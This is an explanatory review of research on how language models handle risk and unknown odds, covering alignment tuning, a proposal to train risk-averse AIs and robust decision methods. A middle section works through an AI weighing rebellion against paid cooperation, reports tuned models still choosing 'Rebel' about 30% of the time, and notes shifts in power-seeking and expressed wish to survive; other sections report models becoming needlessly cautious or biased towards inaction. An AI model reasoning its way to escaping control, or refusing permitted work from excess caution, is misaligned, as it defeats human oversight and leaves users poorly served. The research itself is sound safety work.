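Existing assistants don't follow the pattern closely. Ouyang and colleagues tested 50 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 2B had all gone through alignment training, but their average bets out of $10 were $9.56, $3.39 and nothing, respectively. Models rated as safer in an outside ranking were somewhat more cautious, but the ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Self-descriptions could also be misleading. Zephyr 7B's answers described it as risk-averse 99% of the time, yet its self-rating for willingness to take risks was the highest of all 50 models.

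Ouyang and colleagues worry most about the economic cost of excessive caution. They had the Mistral models read transcripts of managers discussing their company's results and forecast whether the company would invest more or less over the next year. Scores ran from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.050 for the harmless model and 0.001 for the fully tuned one. The models with only one kind of training predicted later investment better than the starting model did, but the fully tuned model's forecasts had no reliable relation to later investment.

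An average near zero does not necessarily indicate caution, because both "no change" and "no information is provided" counted as 0. A model that rarely found an answer in the text would therefore also average near zero. Systematic predictions that companies would cut back would give a negative average.

### More regular choices

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared base models with the assistants developers had made from them. They used a 13-question survey from personal finance, in which riskier answers score more points. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. They also had the models choose between two randomly generated lotteries at a time. They fitted many kinds of utility function to these choices and measured fit as the share of new choices that the best function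 predicted correctly.

| Model | Survey score | After a cautious prompt | After an aggressive prompt | Fit of the best utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.76 | 21.36 | 31.16 | 69.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.64 | 14.69 | 42.15 | 93.88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.92 | 17.92 | 38.16 | 74.86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.72 | 15.92 | 44.60 | 82.72% |
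| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.84 | 24.96 | 33.32 | 73.68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 21.48 | 31.40 | 60.12% |

Instruction tuning lowered the survey scores by about two points for Llama and four for Qwen. All six models stayed in the survey's "average" band, which describes typical people rather than risk-neutral ones. On one question, a risk-neutral agent would choose the riskiest answer, a 5% chance of $100,000, because its average payoff of $5,000 is the highest. Tuning had a larger effect on how regular the choices were. A single utility function predicted nearly 94% of the tuned Llama's choices, compared with about 70% of the base model's.

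A model that chooses more consistently can appear more risk-averse. Wang and colleagues use the same choice rule as Helzner, where β is the model's sensitivity to differences in expected utility. If the safer option's expected utility is higher by 0.1, a model with β = 2 chooses it 55% of the time, and one with β = 30 chooses it 95% of the time. A researcher who counted safe choices would report a large increase in risk aversion, even though both models have the same utility function.

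Something similar may have happened in the Mistral experiment. The starting model's bets out of $10 had a standard deviation of $2.63, which fell to $0.22 after full tuning. The average bet also fell, so greater consistency can't be the whole explanation. But Ouyang and colleagues did not fit utility functions, and their averages don't separate changes in the model's attitude to risk from changes in its randomness.

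The two studies also differ on how tuning affects a model's response to instructions about risk. For Llama, the gap between the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from about 10 points in the base model to 27 in the tuned one. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore made it easier to change a model's apparent attitude to risk by prompting, whereas full tuning on 178 answers made it harder. The difference may arise because developers' training covers far more kinds of request, including many to play a role.

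The regularity did not extend to the last two models in the table. Wang and colleagues describe their further trained models as aligned by human feedback, but one of these two was trained in mathematics and the other to imitate a reasoning model's answers. Their poor fit is therefore weak evidence about preference training. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematical training brought choices closer to expected payoffs. The tests differ, and a reasoning model may behave differently when answering a long series of random lotteries than when working through a few problems.

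### Low bids in the St. Petersburg game

A cautious answer may not come from a stable attitude. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested 28 models on the St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A player flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the average prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), and because the series never ends, the average is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

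With the temperature at 0.7, 26 of the 28 models also gave a finite bid, and the median was $10. Huang and colleagues then changed the rules so that the game stopped after 20 flips, which brings the average prize down to $21. People tend to offer less for this version because it removes the enormous prizes, but 26 of the models switched to bidding exactly the average.

At least half of the 28 models had bid $10 or less for the full game, and all but at most two of those bid $21 for the shortened game, so at least 12 models offered more for the shortened game than for the full one. No utility function that rises with money can justify this, however risk-averse, because the full game always pays at least as much. The models seem to have given a conventional small number when the average payout was infinite and calculated the average when it was finite. The prompt asked only for a number, and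 models might have noticed the inconsistency if they had written out their reasoning.

The other changes gave mixed results. When the game was repeated 100 times with a $100 limit on the bid, about half the models simply bid the full $100. Telling a model that it had $10,000 instead of $100, or giving it a better-paid occupation, often had little or inconsistent effect.

Huang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of some models. Tuning often lowered the bids and removed some absurd answers, but most of the patterns across variants of the game stayed the same. Instruction tuning can thus make a model's answers look more like a careful person's without making the model respond to changed odds as that person would.

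### Why someone would want a risk-averse AI

Accidental caution may make a financial adviser less useful, but Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should deliberately train AIs to have a particular kind of caution, as a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals nobody intended. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it would otherwise have little chance of achieving those goals. People could pay it to cooperate, but if it is risk-neutral and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, they would have to offer more than half of everything it could gain by taking over.

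A risk-averse AI would settle for far less. Thornley and MacAskill propose the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, this is the same attitude as that of the agent in the formal models section who valued an even chance of $100 at $38. Utility can never exceed 1, so even control of the universe is worth only slightly more than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. It prefers to cooperate if

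0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds once x is above 100 × log 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. Paid as a continuing wage, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI put the chance of payment at 60%, a promise of $180 would be enough. If it put that chance at 49%, no sum would be, because even unlimited wealth would then be worth only 0.49.

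An agent with an exponential utility function makes the same choice between two gambles however much wealth it already has, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Trainers can also work out the right answer without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to receive.

More risk aversion can make an AI less safe. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk-aversion parameter α is 0.01, but steals if α is 0.1, because theft then has an expected utility of about 0.63 and cooperation only 0.51. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the offer needed to make the AI cooperate would still be about $3.9 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could be worth paying for a very capable AI's work.

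Thornley and MacAskill also argue that such an AI need not be overly cautious with other people's money. Its owner could pay it in ways that encourage bolder choices on the owner's behalf, as investment firms do with cautious traders. But the plan gives little protection against an AI that is almost certain it would win. A risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might also refuse a very beneficial task because of a tiny extra chance of disaster, so they advise against that combination.

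In practice, the AI would have to estimate both its chance of success and the chance that people would pay, because nobody would tell it these odds as they would in a lottery. The calculation treats each chance as a single number, so it assumes that the AI is neutral to ambiguity.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on small gambles is enough. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small assistant model, on choices with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 to define the right answers. They then gave it gambles with prizes many orders of magnitude larger, where it chose between a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a smaller amount and a "Rebel" option with a worse chance of an enormous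 one.

| Training | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Worked answers | about 70% |
| Worked answers, including exact ties | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Changing the model's internal activations | 39% |

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the training sets. The first method used 1,000 worked answers. The second replaced 300 of them with questions in which two or three options were equally good. The third used 600 pairs of answers, with the risk-averse answer in each pair marked as preferable to the one with the highest average payoff. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta.

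Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's assistant training, yet it nearly always took the long shot with the higher average payoff (the 2% starting figure). This is consistent with *Sparks of Rationality*, where the smaller Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral in lotteries. Ordinary assistant training had not made either model strongly averse to known risks.

A model could choose correctly at very large stakes without learning the utility curve. When α is 0.01, the utility of $1,000 is already within 0.00005 of the maximum, so the right choice between two enormous prizes is the more likely one, and a model could learn just that rule. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues included questions in which the most likely payoff is too small to be worth taking, like the theft of $10.

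The learned caution partly carried over when the prizes were hours of computing time, lives saved or money for a user instead of money for the AI. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But even the best versions chose "Rebel" about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe.

The exponential target can also require choices that most people would find strange. In one of the medium-sized questions, which Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, the AI has $70,000. Option A gives an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. Option B gives a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The right answer under this target is A, so the AI gives up about $664,500 in average winnings to lower its chance of ruin by eight percentage points.

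### Caution as a trait of character

Dhoot and colleagues instead described the attitude in words. They wrote 12 versions of a short first-person document about what kind of agent the model is. One line reads "I am risk-averse, not timid", and another explains that extra money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for the model. Every version also specified the exponential function with α = 0.01.

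The researchers trained a model, the student, by having it respond to 960 open-ended situations involving money, research budgets, charity and other matters. A frozen copy of the same model, with the document in its prompt, served as the teacher. At each step, the training moved the student's probabilities for the next piece of text towards the teacher's, until the student behaved more as if the document were in its own prompt. None of the situations was a choice between two options with numerical odds, so the later test used a format absent from training.

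The experiment used two Qwen and two Gemma models, ranging from 9 to 31 billion parameters. All four followed the document well when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students came close to matching their teachers, while the Qwen students improved much less. The amount of training made the most difference. The Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens (pieces of text), then improved sharply. Statements about identity worked better than step-by-step procedures in all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

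On the standard test, character training did about as well as training on the test's own format. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by putting the choice inside a longer task, having the model act through a software tool, or replacing numerical odds with words. On four such tests of risk aversion, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers or pairs. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When there was no list of options, models trained by the older methods often put their whole budget into the gamble.

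In the Gemma models, the trait transferred strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. Dhoot and colleagues count full transfer as success, but weak transfer may be preferable for a user's money, since Thornley and MacAskill want an AI that is cautious with its own resources and can still take worthwhile risks for its employer. An adviser that applied α = 0.01 to a pension fund would be far more conservative than anything that worried Ouyang and colleagues.

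Some models became too cautious. One set of questions used gambles close to the point where the exponential agent is indifferent, and rewarded the model for taking the slightly favourable ones. The largest Gemma student, which had learned to be risk-averse but not to what degree, answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question.

The most consistent side effect was a stronger preference for smaller rewards now over larger rewards later, which appeared in all four models. This could make the payment scheme more expensive. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for work that people can't yet judge, and at a 10% yearly discount, the promised $394 would have to rise to about $633 for a five-year wait. An AI that discounted the future more heavily would require more. Power-seeking changed modestly, and the models' expressed wish to survive changed in different directions.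 General knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores.

### By-products and deliberate settings

Developers can also train models towards other risk attitudes. Wang and colleagues used a utility function to choose answers to a set of lotteries, then trained models on those answers. According to the project page for *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, this moved the models' choices towards those implied by the function, and training on pairs of better and worse answers worked best. Putting examples in the prompt mostly failed on new questions. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to match a model's risk attitude to that of a particular persona.

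Ordinary instruction tuning therefore most clearly makes models choose more regularly and respond more strongly to instructions about risk. Whether it also makes them generally risk-averse is less clear. Narrow tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made a small Mistral model risk-averse, with signs that it was giving fixed answers, but assistants that have gone through their developers' full training range from near-neutral to very cautious.

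Deliberate training can set the direction of a model's attitude to stated odds and, to some extent, its strength. It can't yet guarantee that the attitude will hold at stakes far beyond those in training. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, one reader said they would be surprised if anything like current techniques achieved this for a superintelligent AI. One of the proposal's authors replied that they were also unsure, but thought the chances were good enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and somewhat better for less powerful AIs.

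## Whether alignment training changes attitudes to ambiguity

No published experiment appears to have given a language model the same ambiguous bets before and after alignment training. The assistants that almost always chose the known urn may have learned to do so from human raters, or their base models may already have tended to choose it. But researchers have measured other effects of training, such as how confidently models answer factual questions and whether they prefer doing nothing. These findings suggest four ways training could affect choices between known and unknown odds, not all in the same direction.

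### The nearest experiments

*Sparks of Rationality* includes urn choices by two versions of the open model Olmo3-7B, one that follows instructions and one that reasons before it answers. Both had been through further training, so neither shows how the model chose before that training. Most models in the study also chose the urn with known odds far more often than people do, and so consistently that a real difference between two versions could easily go undetected.

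Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their aligned versions, but the odds in their lotteries were known. A typical problem offered a choice between a 60% chance of $10, otherwise $2, and an 80% chance of $7, otherwise $1. About 30 people had answered each of 1,001 such problems. The researchers measured how closely the probability a model gave each option tracked the share of people who chose it. Among the 90 usable model pairs, the aligned version tracked people's choices better about 2.2 times as often as the base version did.

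In games that lasted several rounds, such as bargaining, the base version did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of and away from things they actually do, such as bluffing and retaliating. This idea makes no clear prediction for Ellsberg's problems, because a decision theory textbook may recommend neutrality towards ambiguity, while many people, like Savage, stand by their choice of the known urn.

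### Raters who prefer known odds

*Behavioral Economics of AI* conjectures, but does not test, that human feedback helped make larger and newer models more human-like on questions about preferences. On ten questions about beliefs, these models became more rational instead. The people giving feedback could have contributed to both trends, since they can check a probability against a correct answer but can't check a preference that way.

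Preference training could also turn a mild human tendency into a very strong one. In a standard version, the training aims for

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the answer's reward, estimated from raters' comparisons, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting version. Suppose 59% of raters prefer an answer that chooses the known urn, the same as the median share of ambiguity-averse people in the review of 39 experiments. The usual way of estimating rewards gives that answer an advantage of log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If the starting model chose each urn half the time, then with β = 1 the trained model would choose the known urn 59% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it would do so about 97% of the time.

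This calculation shows only that alignment training could change attitudes to ambiguity in this way. Raters seldom compare answers about urns, so the preference would have to carry over from other requests, such as advice on whether to buy a familiar product or an untried one.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that tuning makes models treat uncertainty as people do. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compared models' uncertainty about answers with people's. On nearly every measure in the main comparison, instruction-tuned models resembled people less than their base versions did, although the resemblance was weak or patchy on some sets of questions. Uncertainty about an answer differs from an attitude to a bet, so human raters could still have passed on a dislike of unknown odds to the models.

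### Rewards for hedging and refusing

Raters may prefer answers that express doubt, and developers reward models for refusing dangerous requests. Either could teach a model to be cautious whenever information is missing. This would fit the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that a small model became cautious after training on examples that included refusals, although their main gambles had known odds.

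*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how current models describe probabilities in words and found that they often chose hesitant terms where the data supported a clearer statement. Telling the models the most likely value and the sample size did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing words rather than working out the odds. The paper adds that some of this caution may be sensible, since models may choose their words more carefully when discussing floods or medicine than entertainment. These findings do not show that alignment training caused the hesitancy.

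A model that uses hesitant words may not bet cautiously. It could write that red is merely "possible" and still value a bet on red as much as one with a known 50% chance. If a researcher lets the model decline to bet, it may also decline when it knows the odds, so its refusals would be evidence of ambiguity aversion only if it declined more often when the odds were unknown.

### Grading that rewards guessing

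Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model trained on such scores should learn to guess. More generally, suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·c.

This is positive when p > c/(1 + c). A subjective expected utility (SEU) agent that values every point equally therefore answers when p is above 50% if c = 1, and above 75% if c = 3. If c = 0, it answers whenever it has any chance of being right.

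Now suppose the agent knows only that its chance of being right is between 0.3 and 0.7. An SEU agent might use an estimate of 0.5, while a maxmin agent that takes the whole range as its credal set uses 0.3.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Value of answering to the SEU agent | Value of answering to the maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, so it answers | 0.3, so it answers |
| 0.6 | 0.2, so it answers | −0.12, so it abstains |
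| 1 | 0, so it is indifferent | −0.4, so it abstains |
| 2 | −0.5, so it abstains | −1.1, so it abstains |

The two agents strictly disagree only when the penalty is between about 0.43 and 1. A penalty of 0.6 would therefore make a better test than a penalty of 1, at which the SEU agent is indifferent between the options. The researcher would also need a matching question with known probabilities, such as guessing the colour of a ball from urn A, to rule out ordinary risk aversion.

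With no penalty, both agents answer, so this kind of grading teaches a model to answer without rewarding more or less ambiguity aversion. A penalty could have more effect on the attitude itself, because training reinforces whatever earns the best average score. Suppose the model is right on half of the questions where it could only place its chance of being right between 0.3 and 0.7. With a penalty of 0.6, answering these questions earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so training would reinforce answering and push the model towards the choices of an SEU agent with accurate estimates. Whether that habit would carry over to urns is conjecture.

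The evidence on training and confidence is more direct. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two open models through successive stages of training and tested them on 22,267 trivia questions. Zephyr started as a base version of Mistral-7B and was trained on demonstrations, then on preferences. Tülu 3 started as Llama 3.1 8B and went through the same two stages, followed by training in which an automatic check passed or failed each answer. If the check passes only correct answers, abstaining and answering wrongly get the same reward, as when c = 0.

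At every stage of training, the models put more of their probability on a single first word, and confident wrong answers became more common. This began with training on demonstrations and continued through preference training, so pass-or-fail grading can't be the only cause. Shapira and colleagues also cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which tuning worsened calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

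These results concern confidence, not willingness to abstain, but overconfidence can look like neutrality towards ambiguity. Suppose a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. A model that is right 40% of the time but puts its chance at 70% will answer, and will lose 0.2 points per question on average. It answers because its estimate is wrong, so its behaviour is not evidence of how it would treat a chance it recognised as unknown. The same model could also sound hesitant, because its wording and the probabilities behind its answers can change separately.

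Reasoning training may matter in another way. Ge and colleagues found that mathematical training brought models' choices closer to expected payoffs, as expected from the grading route, but their result doesn't cover bets with unknown odds.

### A learned preference for inaction

Alignment training may also make models more likely to choose inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports on a University College London study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. The researchers gave moral dilemmas and questions about cooperation to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared the answers with those of 285 people in the United States.

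One question was about a person who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. People chose the altruistic option in such questions about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reversed the question so that "no" meant the opposite. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

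The last of the study's four experiments compared three versions of Llama 3.1: a base model, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". Centaur lacked them, so not all tuning produces these biases, and something in the chatbot's training probably matters.

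This is the closest thing to before-and-after evidence for any of the four routes, but it comes from a single model family and moral questions, not bets. The answer format may also account for part of the tendency to say "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separately varied the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels in 1.35 million trials with ten leading models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word "yes" or "no" and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no difference between a question and its reversal but had a hidden bias towards one verdict. Huang tested the yes–no bias, not the preference for inaction, which could still be genuine.

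A preference for inaction could easily be mistaken for ambiguity aversion. A coding agent that keeps an old library with a known failure rate avoids both unknown odds and switching. The ordinary urn problem does not have this difficulty, because choosing either urn is an act. A researcher could separate the two by telling the model that it already holds a ticket for the unknown urn and may exchange it for one on the known urn. An ambiguity-averse model should exchange the ticket, while a model that only prefers inaction should keep it.

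### Probabilities given in words

Dhoot and colleagues came closer to testing ambiguity in one test of risk-averse training by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The table shows the share of 64 questions on which each model chose the correct option for their risk-averse agent.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
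| None beyond the released assistant | 70% | 19% | 86% | 97% |
| Description of character in the prompt | 97% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Worked answers | 91% | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| Worked answers, including exact ties | 77% | 83% | 98% | 91% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 20% | 66% | 86% | 92% |
| Character training | 100% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

All four models did well after character training, though the researchers had picked the best of twelve versions of each, using only the tests with numerical odds. The pairs had no consistent effect, lowering the smaller Qwen's score by 50 percentage points and raising the larger one's by 47. The larger Gemma's perfect score after character training is little evidence of how it understood the words, because it may have picked the cautious option whatever they were. In a separate test, where it could divide a budget between a gamble and a safe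 option, it never put anything into the gamble.

The released Gemma assistants had more puzzling results. They chose correctly 86% and 97% of the time when the odds were in words, but only 33% and 36% of the time in a test that kept the numbers and had the model act through a software tool. Perhaps a model without numbers to multiply picks the likelier prize instead of the larger average payoff. But the questions also differed in other ways, and the larger Qwen scored lower with words (19%) than with the tool (57%).

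The test can't measure ambiguity aversion, because it described the odds of both options in words and never offered a known chance against a vague one. Vague words also don't force a model to consider several probabilities. It can read "likely" as 75% and calculate as usual, and the character descriptions told the model to turn words into numbers first. The scoring also treats each phrase as a single number. The top row doesn't show what the models did before alignment training, since all four were already assistants.

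Other researchers' methods would bring the test closer to ambiguity. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) contains a prompt in which the model chooses between a stated percentage chance of $100 and a chance described only in words. Varying the percentage would give a matching probability for each phrase. A low matching probability could just mean that the model reads "likely" as a small number, so the researcher should also ask about a bet against the same event. If the model treats a bet on a "likely" event as equal to a known 65% chance, and a bet against it as equal to a known 25% chance, the two add up to only 90%, whereas any single reading of "likely" would make them add up to 100%.

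*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) provides another useful check by having models convert a numerical probability into a phrase and back. A model that returned a very different number would be an unreliable subject for any test that expresses probabilities in words.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The models needed for a direct test already exist. The developers of Tülu 3 released a version from each stage of its training, so a researcher could offer the same bets to the base model, the version trained on demonstrations, the version trained on preferences and the final version.

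One suitable design would use two bags of 100 balls. The known bag has ten balls of each of ten colours, while the other has up to ten colours in an unknown mixture. Each bet covers either one colour or nine, so a neutral agent that treats the colours alike would put the chance of drawing a covered colour at 10% or 90%. The model stands to either win or lose $100. Combining known or unknown odds, gains or losses, and low or high likelihood gives eight conditions, or 32 across the four versions.

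The researcher would find the sure amount that the model values as much as each bet on the known bag, and the model's matching probability for each bet on the unknown bag. Separate questions would let the model abstain or keep a ticket it already holds.

Base models are hard to test because they may continue the question instead of answering it. Shapira and colleagues got around this by ending the prompt with a partly written answer and measuring the probability of each possible choice. They excluded pairs in which either model gave the available choices less than 80% of its probability on average, and repeated the comparison with both models in plain text and with both in the chat format. The same method would work for testing attitudes to ambiguity. Because that design relies on matching probabilities, a ceiling on the share of choices would matter less.

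Each explanation predicts a different set of changes.

| Explanation | When the change should appear | Choices with unknown odds | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer known odds | Preference training | Avoids them for likely gains and unlikely losses, but seeks them for unlikely gains and likely losses, as people tend to | Choices with known odds need not change |
| Developers reward hedging or refusing | Demonstrations or preference training | Avoids them in all four cases | Refuses more bets, perhaps including known ones |
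| Grading rewards guessing | Training with automatic checks | No change, or a move towards neutrality in all four cases | Abstains less, even when wrong answers carry a penalty |
| Training teaches inaction | Demonstrations or preference training | No change when both options require action | Keeps whichever ticket it holds |
| Training only makes choices more regular | Any stage | Matching probabilities stay the same | Chooses more consistently on either side of the point of indifference |

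If the base model already had low matching probabilities for likely gains and alignment training didn't change them, the ambiguity aversion would have come from the original training text.

A single series of versions can't fully separate the effects of the stages, because each stage builds on the last. For example, preference training might have an effect only after certain demonstrations. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses the same problem in a study of how training affects models' values. It compares five training paths, all of which begin with demonstrations that teach the models to answer with an option number. The paths differ in what follows: nothing, preference training, reward training, or both in either order. Most of the stages before the last used balanced data, so that the models usually entered the final stage without a strong leaning.

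A study of ambiguity could follow the same five paths and run each several times, since two training runs on the same data can produce different habits. It could also train one copy of the model on rater comparisons that favour options with known odds in everyday advice, another on comparisons that favour unknown odds, and a third on a balanced mixture. If the copies then had different matching probabilities for the bags, that would suggest that preferences about everyday advice can change a model's attitude to ambiguity. To find out whether developers' actual training has this effect, researchers would still need to check which kind of advice the developers' raters prefer.

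## Distribution shift as a set of possible probabilities

Engineers can also deliberately make an AI system cautious about unknown probabilities. A common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it is used in.

Suppose a coding agent can upgrade a program to the new release of a library (action A) or patch the old release (action B). If the program is compatible with the new release, the upgrade saves an engineer 10 minutes. If not, it wastes 20. The patch always saves 5. In training, 90% of programs were compatible, so A saves 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes on average and is the better choice. A bank then starts using the agent on programs much older than those in the training data. The agent now needs the probability that one of these older programs is compatible. The designers expect it to be below 90%, but they don't know how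 far below.

### Randomness, ignorance and wrong models

In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) separates several reasons why an agent may not know what will happen. One is randomness in the world. Even if the agent knew that exactly 70% of the bank's programs were compatible, it couldn't tell whether the next upgrade would work, and more data about the overall rate wouldn't change that. Another is ignorance of the rate itself, which more data does reduce. An agent has only a rough estimate of the rate after seeing 100 programs, but a very good one after seeing 100,000.

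The agent's model may also be wrong. If the agent assumes that a program's age makes no difference, more data of the same kind will only make it more confident in a figure that is wrong for old programs. Simeone notes that such assumptions let an agent learn from less data but can introduce an error that no amount of data removes.

Under distribution shift, an agent can know the training distribution perfectly and still not know the probabilities at the bank. Records from the bank would help it learn them, but it has to act before it has those records. The signs it relies on may also predict outcomes differently there. For example, a program that passes its tests may be less likely to be compatible at the bank than in training, because the bank's tests are less thorough.

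A subjective expected utility (SEU) agent can be cautious about distribution shift without being ambiguity averse. If it assigns equal probability to the bank's rate being 90% or 70%, it averages the two to 80%, values A at 4 minutes and chooses B. The methods below are for designers who have no good basis for assigning such probabilities.

### From one distribution to a worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the single probability distribution in a decision problem with a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field, which they trace to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A common version has four steps:

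1. Choose a nominal distribution q, usually the one estimated from the training data.
2. Choose a distance D(p, q) that measures how far another distribution p is from q.
3. Choose a radius r. The credal set Π contains every p with D(p, q) ≤ r.
4. Choose the action with the highest worst-case value, which means solving

max over actions a of [ min E_p[U(a)], taken over all p in Π ].

The last step is the maxmin rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which Kuhn and colleagues name as a foundation of the field. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the credal set from an agent's choices, whereas here an engineer constructs it.

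For the coding agent, q gives the good state, in which the program is compatible, a probability of 0.9. Total variation is a simple measure of the distance between two distributions. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With only two states, this is the difference between their probabilities for the good state. If the good state has probability p, action A is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20. The lowest p within radius r of q is 0.9 − r, so A's worst case is 7 − 30r. Action B is worth 5 in either state.

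| Radius | Lowest chance of the good state | Worst-case value of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 7 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 5.5 | A |
| 0.067 | 0.833 | 5 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | B |

The payoffs and the training data are the same in every row, so the agent's choice depends only on the radius. If there is no shift and the bank's rate is really 90%, a cautious agent that chooses B loses 2 minutes per program compared with A, but it gains 4 minutes if the rate is really 70%.

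### Replacing the radius with a penalty

Instead of a hard limit, a designer can use the relative-entropy penalty of Hansen and Sargent's multiplier model. The value of an action is then

V = min { Σ p(s)·U(s) + θ·Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)) }, taken over all p.

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each p(s) equal to a constant, since the probabilities must add up to 1. This gives U(s) + θ·log(p(s)/q(s)) + θ = constant, and therefore

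p(s) = q(s)·exp(−U(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−U/θ)].

The worst case thus shifts probability towards the states with low payoffs, and does so more strongly when θ is small. Substituting it back, log(p(s)/q(s)) is −U(s)/θ − log Z, so the penalty equals −E_p[U] − θ·log Z. The two expected payoffs cancel and leave

V = −θ·log E_q[exp(−U/θ)].

This is Strzalecki's version of the multiplier formula, without the minimum. For the coding agent, A is worth 5.24 minutes when θ is 30 and 4.03 minutes when θ is 20. The agent switches to B when θ falls below about 27.

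*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) explains that the penalty's θ can serve as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on relative entropy, the rate at which the worst case would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. But the penalty and the limit don't always lead to the same choice, even when θ matches. With a limit of 0.021, the chance of the good state can fall to 0.833, and the agent is indifferent between A and B. A penalty with a θ of about 51 produces the same worst-case distribution for A. An agent with that penalty adds it to the expected payoff of 5, values A at 6.07, and so chooses A.

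Investors show a similar difference. According to *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), an investor with a suitable radius holds the same portfolio as one with the matching penalty. But a large enough radius can keep an investor out of the market, whereas an investor with a penalty always trades at least a little.

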